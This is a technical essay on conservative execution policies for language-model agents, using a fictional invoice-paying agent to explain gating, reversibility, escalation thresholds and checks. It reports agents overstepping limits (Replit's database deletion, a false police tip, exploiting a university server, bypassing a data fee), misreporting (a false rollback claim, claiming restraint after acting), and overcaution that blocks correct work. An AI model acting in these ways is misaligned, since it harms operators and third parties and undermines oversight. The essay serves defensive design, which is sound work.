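# Conservative execution policies for language-model agents in medicine, finance, law and robotics

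## What conservative execution is and why a capable agent needs it

A conservative execution policy is a set of rules for what an AI agent may do on its own. An agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that can use tools to search a database, enter an order in a hospital's record system, release a payment or move a robot arm. For each action the model proposes, the policy determines whether it goes ahead, waits for a check or a person's approval, or is blocked, and what record the operator keeps of it. The policy is conservative because it delays an action when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo and nobody can yet tell whether the action is right.

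Such rules matter more as agents move from looking things up to doing things. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 28% of organisations already had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. In the same survey, 72% of health industry leaders said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from IT. Imprivata, the security company that commissioned the survey, has an interest in alarming figures, but even half that share would mean many agents were in use without formal approval.

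### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. A second program turns some of that text into actions. It gives the model the task, a list of available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model then generates either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short structured request such as "look up purchase order 4471". If the model generates a tool call, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the record. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit on time or cost.

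Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) represent an agent's plan as a sequence of actions, $\pi = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing safe behaviour. They pair each action $a_i$ with the state $s_i$ just before it. The pairing matters because the same action can be right in one state and wrong in another. For example, paying a supplier €900 on Monday may be correct, but paying the same €900 again on Tuesday is a duplicate.

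A tool call in the loop has no effect until the surrounding program runs it, so other software can always intervene between the proposal and its execution. A check at that point, outside the agent, is called a gate.

If a chatbot gives a wrong dose, harm depends on someone reading the answer and acting on it, so the reader is a last check, however weak. If an agent enters the wrong dose in the record system, the order may be on its way to the ward before anyone has read it. A consequential action is one that, like entering this order, changes something outside the agent. The same system often allows both reading and consequential actions. For example, an agent can search a supplier register without changing anything, but editing a bank account number there can redirect every later payment.

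### An agent that pays invoices

The worked example from here on is a mid-sized wholesaler that uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The company, the agent and all their numbers are fictional.

About 1,000 invoices a month arrive in a shared mailbox. The agent reads each one, then looks up the purchase order (what the company agreed to buy and at what price), the delivery note, the supplier's entry in the register and the list of past payments. It can draft a payment, release a payment and write to the supplier. It may pay invoices of up to €2,000 on its own authority if the supplier is already in the register and the invoice is against an open purchase order. Anything else needs a member of the accounts team. The agent may not add a supplier or change a supplier's bank details.

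An agent that pays invoices can lose money through ordinary errors, without any malice. A supplier sends the same invoice twice, once with a hyphen in the invoice number and once without, and the agent treats them as two. It misreads a decimal point, pays in euros an amount billed in dollars, or confuses two suppliers with nearly identical names. *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected* (Bacudo, 2026) gives a rough idea of which errors account for the most money. Trustmi, a company that sells payment checks, examined $240 billion of business payments over a year and caught $5 billion worth of errors before the money left, or one dollar in every 48. Duplicates made up about half of that value, data-entry mistakes and currency mismatches 20% each, and payments to the wrong business or with a processing step missing the rest. The total comes from a vendor advertising its own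 product, but the ranking is still informative. Such errors persist even in large firms that already match purchase orders, require approvals and search for duplicates, so an agent that takes over this work inherits a process that already lets errors through.

Fraud is another risk. Someone posing as a real supplier emails the mailbox to announce a new bank account. The agent reads that email in the same stream of text as its genuine instructions and may act on it.

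The way a company connects the agent to its systems can make all of this worse. In an accounts department, one person usually adds suppliers, another approves invoices and a third releases the money, so that one error or one dishonest clerk is not enough to send an improper payment. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, procurement, accounts and payment systems can put those separate controls under a single identity. The invented wholesaler avoids the worst of this by not letting the agent edit the supplier register.

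### Four responses to a proposed action

A conservative execution policy can now have a more exact definition. It is a rule that takes a proposed action, together with the state in which the agent proposes it, and returns one of four responses:

- Execute. The program runs the action at once. The invoice agent may look up any purchase order and save any draft in this way.
- Check first. The action takes effect only if an automatic test passes. A payment of €1,200 goes out once software outside the model has confirmed that the amount matches the order and that no earlier payment covers the same invoice.
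- Ask a person. The case goes to somebody with the authority to decide it, a step known as escalation. An invoice for €8,400 takes this route, as does a small one that differs from its order.
- Refuse. The action does not happen, whatever reasons the model generates for it. Changing a supplier's bank details belongs here.

Whether an agent should execute an action, ask first or refuse depends largely on how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could reverse it, as the next section discusses. By definition, a conservative policy also requires the agent to ask or refuse when its writers did not anticipate an action. A policy that lets the agent execute any action it does not mention is just a list of bans, and it protects only against mistakes that somebody foresaw.

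### Why a good average is not enough

A natural objection is that a sufficiently good agent doesn't need conservative execution. A company might well prefer an agent that gets 99% of its steps right to a tired clerk.

Consider what 99% means over a whole task. If an agent takes 20 steps, and each step succeeds with probability 0.99 independently of the others, the chance that all 20 succeed is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82.$$

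An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time makes at least one error in nearly one in five 20-step tasks. If the invoice agent takes 20 steps per invoice at that rate, about 180 of its 1,000 monthly invoices contain a fault. The chance of a fault-free run falls to about 61% at 50 steps and about 37% at 100. To complete 99% of 20-step tasks without a fault, the agent needs a success rate of about 99.95% per step, or one error in roughly 2,000 steps.

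The 82% figure depends heavily on the assumption that steps fail independently, and real agents violate it because their errors cluster. For example, a badly scanned invoice may spoil five steps in a row while the next hundred invoices go through cleanly. For the same average error rate per step, clustering leaves more runs free of faults. The loop also gives the agent a chance to notice a strange result and correct itself. So 82% illustrates how fast small error rates add up and is not a forecast for a particular system. Better models raise the per-step success rate, but companies tend to respond by giving them longer tasks, which also raises the exponent.

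An average also hides the size of the errors. Suppose two versions of the invoice agent run without payment limits, and each handles 990 of 1,000 invoices correctly. Both score 99%, but the first makes ten bookkeeping slips that cost €20 each to correct, €200 in all, while the second makes nine such slips and sends €60,000 to a stranger. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual way of testing agents for this reason. A mean success rate counts a harmless formatting error the same as a deleted file, and it can give the same score to an agent that fails on a recognisable kind of task and one that fails at random. The paper tested 15 models on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. It leaves its safety measure out of the overall reliability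 score because averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Stronger models have appeared since, but an operator cannot assume that a higher score means rare, severe failures are gone.

### What has gone wrong in practice

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose platform builds software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reports, largely from Lemkin's own posts, that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system, and despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data by hand. SaaStr, the business community Lemkin founded,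 attributes the bad advice to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups.

Press coverage focused on the agent's apology, which described it as having panicked. That text is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model will generate a plausible confession when asked for one. It matters more that the freeze and the approval rule were only instructions, and the agent still had working access to the live data. Replit then restricted that access by automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also improved rollback and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

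The second case shows a gap in the instructions themselves. In a test at Anthropic on 18 July 2026, the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police, and the model submitted an invented sighting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions barred purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and any destructive submission, but "did not rule out form submissions." A rule requiring approval for any submission to an outside website would have held the tip for review, even if no one had foreseen this kind of page.

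The harm was small because the tip landed in spam and never reached investigators. But Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic shut down the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests.

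The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and some of the others are relevant to whether a more capable agent still needs a policy. Bot Mutiny describes how Claude Mythos Preview, unable to reach a university's online tool that it needed for an analysis, found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5 obtained an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database behind it without paying the fee. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping, and judged the real-world impact minimal. But these workarounds took skill, and a weaker model would have given up. With this kind of failure, a more capable model can find more ways around a restriction.

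An agent can also do harm while working as its makers intended. Bettelheim describes a 2024 case in Ontario in which a meeting assistant made by Otter joined a hospital physicians' meeting through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The product is meant to send notes to invitees, but doing so was wrong in these circumstances, and checking the recipient list first could have caught the error.

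### Caution has victims too

Holding an agent back also does harm. An antibiotic order that waits two hours for a signature may reach the patient too late. A small supplier whose correct invoice sits in a queue may be unable to pay its staff. These harms are easy to overlook because a late payment, unlike a wrong one, usually doesn't lead to an incident report. They also fall unevenly. Rural hospitals with tight budgets and overworked staff may need AI the most, as Bettelheim notes, but they also have the fewest people free to approve an agent's proposals.

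An evaluation of a policy therefore has to count both the wrong actions it lets through and the right actions it delays or blocks. Suppose that 20 of the wholesaler's 1,000 monthly invoices should not be paid, that each wrong payment costs €3,000 on average, and that each correct invoice held for review costs €25 in staff time, late fees and lost discounts. Suppose also that the human reviewers never miss an error, which is a generous assumption. The following comparison of three policies also uses invented figures.

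| Policy | Wrong payments made | Correct invoices delayed | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everything | 20 | 0 | €60,000 |
| Ask a person about everything | 0 | 980 | €24,500 |
| Hold 100 suspicious invoices, 16 of them wrong | 4 | 84 | €14,100 |

The selective policy is cheapest at these prices, but the ranking depends on them. If a delay cost less than about €13, asking about everything would be cheapest, and if it cost more than about €570, paying everything would be cheapest. In emergency medicine, a delay can do far more harm than many mistakes. Whether a policy is safe therefore depends on how much harm delays and mistakes each cause.

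There is some evidence that simply blocking unsafe actions works badly even as a safety measure. Dantas and colleagues report a study of agents that carry out transactions with tools, in which a gate stopped 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and without breaking a rule, because after each block they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the survey calls for independent replication, but the result fits Anthropic's cases, in which agents that met only a refusal kept looking for a way to finish. Asking a person gives the agent a legitimate way to continue, provided that the person answers in time. For the wholesaler, the number of correct invoices stuck in the queue and the days they spend there are therefore as much a measure of the policy as the number of wrong payments.

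## Sorting actions by the cost of a mistake and deciding when the agent must ask

The invoice queue stays short only if the wholesaler decides in advance which actions a person should review. Someone who knows the work first lists every tool call the agent can make. Calls to the same tool need separate entries if their effects differ, so releasing a payment to a registered supplier and releasing one to a new supplier count as two actions. For each entry, the policy's writers assess whether anyone could reverse the action, how much harm a mistake would do and who would bear it. They then decide whether the agent should execute the action, check first, ask a person or refuse.

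### Classing the actions

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, from three classes of actions that change something. A reversible action has an exact inverse. For example, deleting a new file undoes its creation. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a second action can make the result acceptable, as when a traveller cancels a ticket and pays a fee. An irreversible action, such as a settled transfer or the deletion of the only copy of a record, has no remedy or one that is too burdensome. The scheme follows the saga pattern from 1980s database research, in which each step of a long transaction has a compensating step to run if a later one fails.

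For the invented wholesaler, the finished list might look like this.

| Action | Class | Harm if wrong, and who bears it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order, delivery note or past payment | Changes nothing | None directly | Execute |
| Save a draft payment | Reversible | A minute of a clerk's time | Execute |
| Release up to €2,000 to a registered supplier against an open order | Compensable if the recipient pays it back | Up to €2,000, borne by the wholesaler | Check first |
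| Release any other payment | Compensable at best | Possibly tens of thousands of euros, borne by the wholesaler | Ask a person |
| Email a supplier to request a missing document | Irreversible | Brief confusion, borne by the supplier | Check first |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Reversible in the register, irreversible once money has left | Every later payment, borne by the wholesaler and the unpaid supplier | Refuse |

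The last two rows show that an action's class alone cannot determine how the agent should respond. A needless email asking for a delivery note does little damage, even though nobody can unsend it. A clerk can correct a bank account number in seconds, but three payments may already have gone to a thief.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) assigns a default response to each of five classes of action. The agent acts freely if the action has no effect, and acts and then notifies someone if it can restore the earlier state. If the action can only be compensated for, the agent asks first or draws on a pre-approved budget. It asks every time if recovery needs a person or an outside process, and it never takes an irreversible action on its own. Waghmare and Sufi applied the scheme, with AI assistance, to 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard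 for connecting models to software. About 62% of the tools change nothing. Of the other 203, 115 were classed as irreversible, largely because the scheme counts any message to an outsider as irreversible. A company that followed the defaults exactly would need a person to approve every email. Waghmare and Sufi do not propose that reversibility replace judgments of severity, which is why the wholesaler's table departs from their default.

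### Degrees of reversibility, and why the class can change

Three classes are coarse. A cancelled booking may cost 2% of its price or 90%, and both are compensable. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use a score from 0 to 1 instead. A human author lists what undoes each tool's effect and gives that remedy a weight. An exact inverse keeps its full weight. A remedy that works only under some condition keeps its weight if the condition holds at that moment and otherwise scores 0. A compensating action loses a fraction for whatever it leaves behind, such as a fee, and an irreversible action scores 0. The score of a recovery sequence $\pi$ is that of its weakest step $u$:

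$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

Suppose an agent's actions are scored by how easily they can be undone, with 0 for those that can't be. In an invented example, moving a hotel booking scores 0.9, cancelling a flight for a fee scores 0.6, and emailing the new itinerary to a client scores 0. The average, 0.5, hides the fact that the email can't be undone, whereas the minimum, 0, shows it. But the score doesn't measure the size of the loss. Unrecoverable transfers of €5 and €50,000 both score 0, so a policy still needs a separate estimate of the harm.

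A strict cut-off on this score can also make results worse. Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer-service tasks, with a gate that refused every call scoring below 0.80. On airline tasks, average task reward rose by 0.11 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four of the weaker models. On retail tasks, it fell by 0.21 and 0.24 for the two strongest models. The gate improved results in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task type. The experiment does not isolate the reason, but it may be that retail customers often want cancellations and exchanges that are hard to reverse, and the gate refused calls when the agent could have asked first.

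The class of an action also depends on the circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi call an action restorable only if the system has a full record of the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. For example, an agent that overwrites the payment terms in a supplier's entry can restore the old terms if it has a saved copy and permission to edit, but only until the supplier reads the new terms and ships goods based on them. An audit log that lists the old terms meets only the first condition.

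Whether an action can be safely undone also depends on what other people do afterward. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited a different paragraph, and restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's edit every time. People who know the scheme can also disagree about which class applies. When Sufi rated a sample of the tools, working largely from AI-proposed ratings, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft registry and 67 were higher. Many of the differences depended on whether an outsider might have noticed the change. A policy should therefore record the conditions next to each class, and treat any unclassified action as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi's software does.

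Zhai and colleagues point out that a better model cannot make a completed action easier to undo. For example, better planning cannot unsend a message. But the people who build the tools can add a cancellation function, or rearrange the work so that the irreversible step comes last, after the agent has had every chance to find a problem.

### How sure the agent must be to act alone

For actions between the clearly harmless and the clearly forbidden, the choice between acting and asking comes down to comparing two expected costs. Let $p$ be the chance that the proposed action is right, $L$ the loss if it is wrong, $h$ the cost of a review and $d$ the share of errors that the reviewer catches. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is $(1-p)L$. If it asks, the company pays $h$ for certain and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is $h + (1-p)(1-d)L$. Acting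 alone is cheaper when

$$(1-p)L < h + (1-p)(1-d)L,$$

which simplifies to $(1-p)dL < h$, or

$$p > 1 - \frac{h}{dL}.$$

The derivation assumes that a caught error costs nothing further and that the reviewer never rejects a correct action.

Suppose a quick review costs the wholesaler €4 of a clerk's time and catches 80% of errors. The agent proposes to pay €1,000. If the likely mistake is a duplicate payment to a long-standing supplier, the supplier will credit the money next month and the loss is €20 of bookkeeping. The threshold is $1 - 4/(0.8 \times 20)$, or 75%. If the likely mistake is a payment to a stranger, and the bank can recover only a fifth of it, the loss is €800 and the threshold rises to 99.4%. The payment is the same size in both cases, but the second is harder to reverse, which increases $L$, the loss that remains after every available remedy.

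The result is sensitive to the cost of review. The earlier comparison of policies used a cost of €25 for holding a correct invoice, including late fees and lost discounts. At that cost, the threshold for an €800 loss falls to about 96%, and for a €20 loss asking is never worth the cost.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same rule for a perfect reviewer, where $d = 1$ and the threshold is $1 - h/L$. A weaker reviewer lowers the threshold, so the agent should act alone more often, because a review that misses many errors is worth less but costs the same.

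The threshold for escalating is different when a person redoes the work instead of checking the agent's proposal. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a junior agent that can hand its task to a more reliable senior one. If the senior is right with probability $q$, a handover costs $\gamma$ and a mistake costs $L$, a junior with no further costs of its own should escalate when its chance of being right is below $q - \gamma/L$. With $q = 0.95$, $\gamma$ = €4 and $L$ = €800, the threshold is 94.5%. This is well below the 99.4% for a reviewer, because someone who starts afresh can get wrong what the agent had right. A junior agent that is 97% sure should therefore keep the task.

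### Where the formula fails

The formula is useful only if $p$ is reliable, and the obvious source for $p$ is the model's own stated confidence. This works only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence. Language models often are not, as a later section on benchmark results discusses. Suppose the agent reports 99.5% confidence on payments with €800 at stake but is right on only 97% of them. Its stated confidence is above the threshold, so it acts alone at an expected cost of €24 per payment, whereas a review would have reduced that to €8.80. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost grows with the size of such a bias in either direction, since an underconfident agent requests unnecessary reviews.

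*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem in content moderation. A second model estimates whether the first model's answer is right, and the operator picks the cut-off that costs least on past cases with known answers. The method needs enough such cases. A threshold of 99.4% allows one error in 160 payments, and the wholesaler would need about 480 consecutive payments of that kind without an error to be 95% confident that the agent meets it.

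For very large losses, no realistic record is long enough to confirm that the agent's error rate is low enough. At $L$ = €60,000, the agent may make at most one error in 12,000 invoices, and confirming that would take about 36,000 faultless invoices, or three years of the wholesaler's entire volume. Expected cost also leaves out the risk of ruin, since a company that can absorb 3,000 losses of €20 may go bankrupt from one loss of €60,000. It also treats all harm as compensable, but money saved on reviews cannot compensate a patient for a fatal dose.

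Whoever writes the policy also chooses $L$, and will naturally count their own losses first. The false homicide tip did Anthropic very little harm. If it had reached investigators, they would have spent time on it, and an innocent person might have come under suspicion. A policy's writers can add such harms to $L$, but they would be deciding how much weight to give a risk to people who never agreed to take it.

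In these cases operators fall back on fixed limits, which depend only on facts that ordinary software can read, such as the amount, the recipient and the type of action. The wholesaler's €2,000 cap and its ban on editing bank details are examples. A cap is crude, because it can hold a €2,100 invoice that the agent would have paid correctly and let through a €1,900 invoice that the agent pays incorrectly. But it still applies when the model is confident but wrong.

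The formula can still help to set the cap. Solved for the loss, it says that an agent with a known success rate should act alone only when

$$L < \frac{h}{d(1-p)}.$$

Suppose the invented agent's payments are right 99.5% of the time after automatic checks, whatever their size. The limit is then a loss of $4/(0.8 \times 0.005)$ = €1,000. If the wholesaler recovers half of a wrong payment on average, that loss corresponds to a €2,000 invoice.

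### What agents do when the choice is theirs

Instead of sorting actions, an operator could tell the model to stop when in doubt. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, October 2025) tested this idea on 12 models using ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools, so that an agent can mishandle a bank account or a smart lock without real damage. The instructions are innocent but leave out something important. In one task, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

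Telling agents that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them that they must quit if they could not rule out harm or lacked information they needed raised it by 0.39, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Results varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and its safety score more than doubled, whereas Llama 3.1 8B quit under 1% and became slightly less safe.

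The tiny loss of helpfulness is less reassuring than it looks. The grading rules gave an agent 2 of 3 points for helpfulness when it quit a risky, ambiguous task to ask for clarification, and baseline agents averaged only about 1. Claude 4 Sonnet could therefore abandon nearly three quarters of its tasks and lose almost no helpfulness. ToolEmu's tasks were also chosen for their hidden risks, so the experiment could not measure how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon ordinary work.

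*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one detail that makes it right to act in the first and wrong in the second. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models did the right thing in 81% of the tasks that called for action and 59% of those that called for restraint. They were no more careful with tasks that would change something than with tasks that only asked for a report, although a conservative policy depends on that distinction. In 2.6% of the restraint tasks, an agent took the action and then told the user that it had held back.

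Newer models are better at handling at least one kind of doubt, where search results indicate that more than one record matches a request. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on requests such as cancelling a named customer's flight when two bookings matched the name. When the search showed one booking but reported a total of two, 23 of 36 earlier agents acted on the visible one in more than half of their runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models always opened the second booking and never acted. But when the search showed only the first match and no sign of another, the same three models acted in 93% to 100% of runs. An agent cannot ask about a record it has no sign of, so the wholesaler's register has to list every supplier with a matching name.

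Zhao and colleagues also ran a small test of reversibility with 13 earlier agents. When the action could be undone, agents that had held back acted more often, but most of the agents that acted told the user about the doubt in no more than half of the runs in which they acted. Making an action reversible protects users only if they know it may need to be undone.

Models also differ greatly in how readily they escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then asked them to either act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Llama 3.3 70B's fitted escalation rate stayed above half even at 100% accuracy. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as a review, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of cost-minimising choices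 from 65% to 87%. These are small or older models, but a company that swaps one model for another may change its escalation policy without noticing.

### A minimum set by rule

A rule outside the model can guarantee that certain cases reach a person. Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, built one for setting up new employees' accounts. The model picks one of three levels of control: standard, enhanced or human approval. Separate software works out the lowest level that company policy permits, and the system applies the stricter of the two. Policy requires human approval for any manager or contractor with high data access. This requirement applied to 43 of the 166 profiles, which the company had invented to resemble its real hires.

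Without the rule, Qwen2.5 sent none of the 43 to a person. It placed them all at the enhanced level, one step too low, but was still right about human approval for 74% of all profiles because most did not need it. With the rule, all 43 went to a person, but the design guaranteed that result, so it is not evidence of the model's judgment. The failure without the rule is also weaker evidence against the model than it first appears, because the prompt did not include the company's policy and Qwen2.5 had to guess the threshold. Both models in the study were small, and a plain rule could have made this decision without a model. Still, companies often have rules that a model has not been given, and the experiment shows that a plausible guess can miss every case that needs human approval.

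The second model, llama3.1, made the opposite error and referred too many profiles to a person. It sent all 43 sensitive profiles, along with ten that did not need referral. Eight needless referrals remained in the run with the rule, because the rule sets a minimum level of control and cannot lower a level that is already too high.

Over-escalation of this kind is itself a failure, and it can happen often. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded agent runs that involved no attack and found that their reversibility gate would have made the agent stop and ask 1,904 times, slightly more than if it had asked before every change. Of the 770 runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an interruption.

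Pacella and colleagues suggest adding upper bounds, so that a policy also limits how cautious the agent may be. The threshold formula gives one such bound. If a review costs €4 and catches 80% of errors, a mistake that would cost the wholesaler less than €5 is not worth sending to a clerk, however unsure the agent is. The wholesaler can let such payments through and check the total once a month, in case the same small error keeps recurring.

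## Checking an action before it takes effect, and undoing it afterwards

The hypothetical wholesaler lets its agent pay a registered supplier up to €2,000 only if an automatic check passes first. In practice this takes several checks, because some of the relevant facts are available as soon as the model proposes the payment and others only when the money leaves.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose the agent proposes to pay €1,200 to supplier 212 for invoice INV-7731. The program around the model then goes through seven steps.

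1. Permission. The program confirms that this agent may use the payment tool. The agent's bank login has no right to add payees, so a request to add one fails whatever the model generates.
2. Argument check. Software tests that the amount is a positive number in the order's currency, and that the supplier and invoice numbers come from records the agent looked up during this task.
3. Rule check. Code applies the limits in company policy, such as the €2,000 cap.
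4. Fresh reading. The agent may have read the order several minutes ago, so the program reads the order, the supplier's entry and past payments again.
5. Staging. The program puts the payment in a queue with everything needed to carry it out, but does not send it.
6. Commit. The program sends the payment to the bank. Until this step, it can drop the payment without any harm.
7. Confirmation. The program asks the bank whether the payment went through and stores the answer. A statement by the model that it has paid the invoice does not count.

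Each check should fail closed, which means the payment stays blocked if the check crashes, times out or gives no clear result. But if the supplier register is down for a day, no payments go out, so blocked payments need to reach a clerk who can deal with the urgent ones.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that a single check at the start cannot replace this series. Software can compare a plan with the user's instructions before it observes anything, but it needs a fresh observation to tell whether current conditions allow the plan. In their example, a care robot has a valid plan to visit Room 15, but a clinical procedure has closed the room. The paper reports no experiment. Its argument concerns when each check runs, so one program could still perform all of them.

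### Rules in code

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, designed a small language for the rule check. A rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), conditions and a response. Their example covers money transfers: before any transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, the user must confirm it. The wholesaler's cap could look like this in the same form:

```
rule @large_payment
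trigger release_payment
check amount_over_2000
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The name after "check" refers to a short function that returns true or false. A rule can list several conditions, and its response applies only if all of them hold. Requiring approval for payments that are large or go to a new supplier therefore takes two rules. The response can stop the task, ask the user, run a preset action or send the problem back to the model to reconsider. Sending it back is the weakest choice, because the model that made the mistake also picks the correction.

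AgentSpec allows any action that activates no rule. To make a set of its rules conservative, the operator therefore has to add one that runs before every action and requires a person's approval unless the action is on an approved list.

Wang and colleagues tested the language on an agent that writes and runs code, with 30 requests for each of 25 kinds of risky program. The rules flagged 333 of the agent's 422 attempts to run code. They flagged 91% when two categories were excluded because the agent's code didn't contain the requested flaw. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, or about one in six. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same 25 risks, so the 91% measures how well the language can express known dangers. Even so, the rules caught only 3 of 25 programs that leak information through side effects such as timing. The checks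 added only milliseconds. The researchers also tried the language on household robots and simulated cars, which the section on robots covers.

### Translating a written policy into rules

A language model can draft these functions from a policy written in ordinary English. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model 75 examples of risky code, and the 25 rules it wrote caught 87% of the risky programs in the remaining cases.

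A rule can run without errors and still mean the wrong thing. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens on toy planning problems, such as building a tower of three blocks. A model translated a description of each problem into PDDL, a formal language that planning software can read. The researchers then compared graphs of the model's version and a correct version to test whether they described the same problem. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% could be solved by planning software, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Dantas and colleagues report that the best model with extra training on such translations reached 34.2%.

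These figures describe 2024 models and puzzles about blocks, so they can't be used to predict how often a current model would get a payment rule wrong. But they show that a translation can run without errors and still be incorrect, so a successful run is poor evidence that it is right. For example, a function meant to enforce the policy "payments above €2,000 need approval" might compare each payment with €2,000. It would run without errors, but it would let the agent settle a €5,700 invoice in three payments of €1,900 without approval. The wholesaler can find such errors by testing the rule on past invoices for which the accounts team knows the right answer, and on some tricky invented ones.

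### A second model as judge

Code checks amounts and dates well, but it cannot easily determine whether an invoice for "site services, March" belongs to an order for forklift repairs. A second language model can review the proposed action instead.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested such judges by planting errors. The study started from 193 correct runs of tasks in a simulated hospital record system and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error. Some copies used another patient's number, others multiplied a dose by ten or left out a required laboratory check. Six models that anyone can download then judged the correct and faulty runs separately. Their score was

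$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty run}) - \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{correct run}),$$

so a judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1.

The information the judges received affected their performance more than the wording of their instructions. When they saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they scored about 0 and flagged 56% of the correct runs. When they also saw the tool calls and the record system's responses, they scored 0.81 on errors that left the final answer unchanged and 0.68 on other errors, and false alarms fell to 7%. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall score, and it made the judges worse at noticing misreported laboratory values. An operator should therefore give a judge the tool calls and the system's responses, and consider leaving out the agent's reasoning.

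MedGemma, a model trained further on medical material, failed to flag four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge's explanation included the fact that a reported value contradicted the record. Together, the six judges scored about 0.85, only slightly above the best single judge's 0.81, because they tended to miss the same errors.

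Rules and judges missed different errors, as the detection rates for a rule-based checker and a majority vote of the judges show.

| Planted error | Rule checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 70% | 35% |
| Order that ignores a laboratory result | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
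| All 416 errors, including other types | 71% | 87% |

Together they caught 97%. The study could not measure how many false alarms the rule checker would raise in practice, because a run counted as correct only if it passed that checker.

Even a good judge raises mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose the wholesaler's judge flags 85% of wrong payments and 3% of correct ones, roughly the rates of one of the best judges in the hospital tasks. If 20 of 1,000 invoices are wrong, it flags 17 of them and 29 correct ones, a manageable number to review. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, it raises about 35 false alarms for each error it catches. A judge that reads the invoice may also follow instructions a fraudster has hidden in it, so it should be able to block a payment but never to override a rule in code.

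### When the data have changed

A colleague may cancel an order, or just correct a typo in the delivery address, after the agent first reads the order but before it makes the payment. A check that blocks the payment after any change to the order will block it in both cases.

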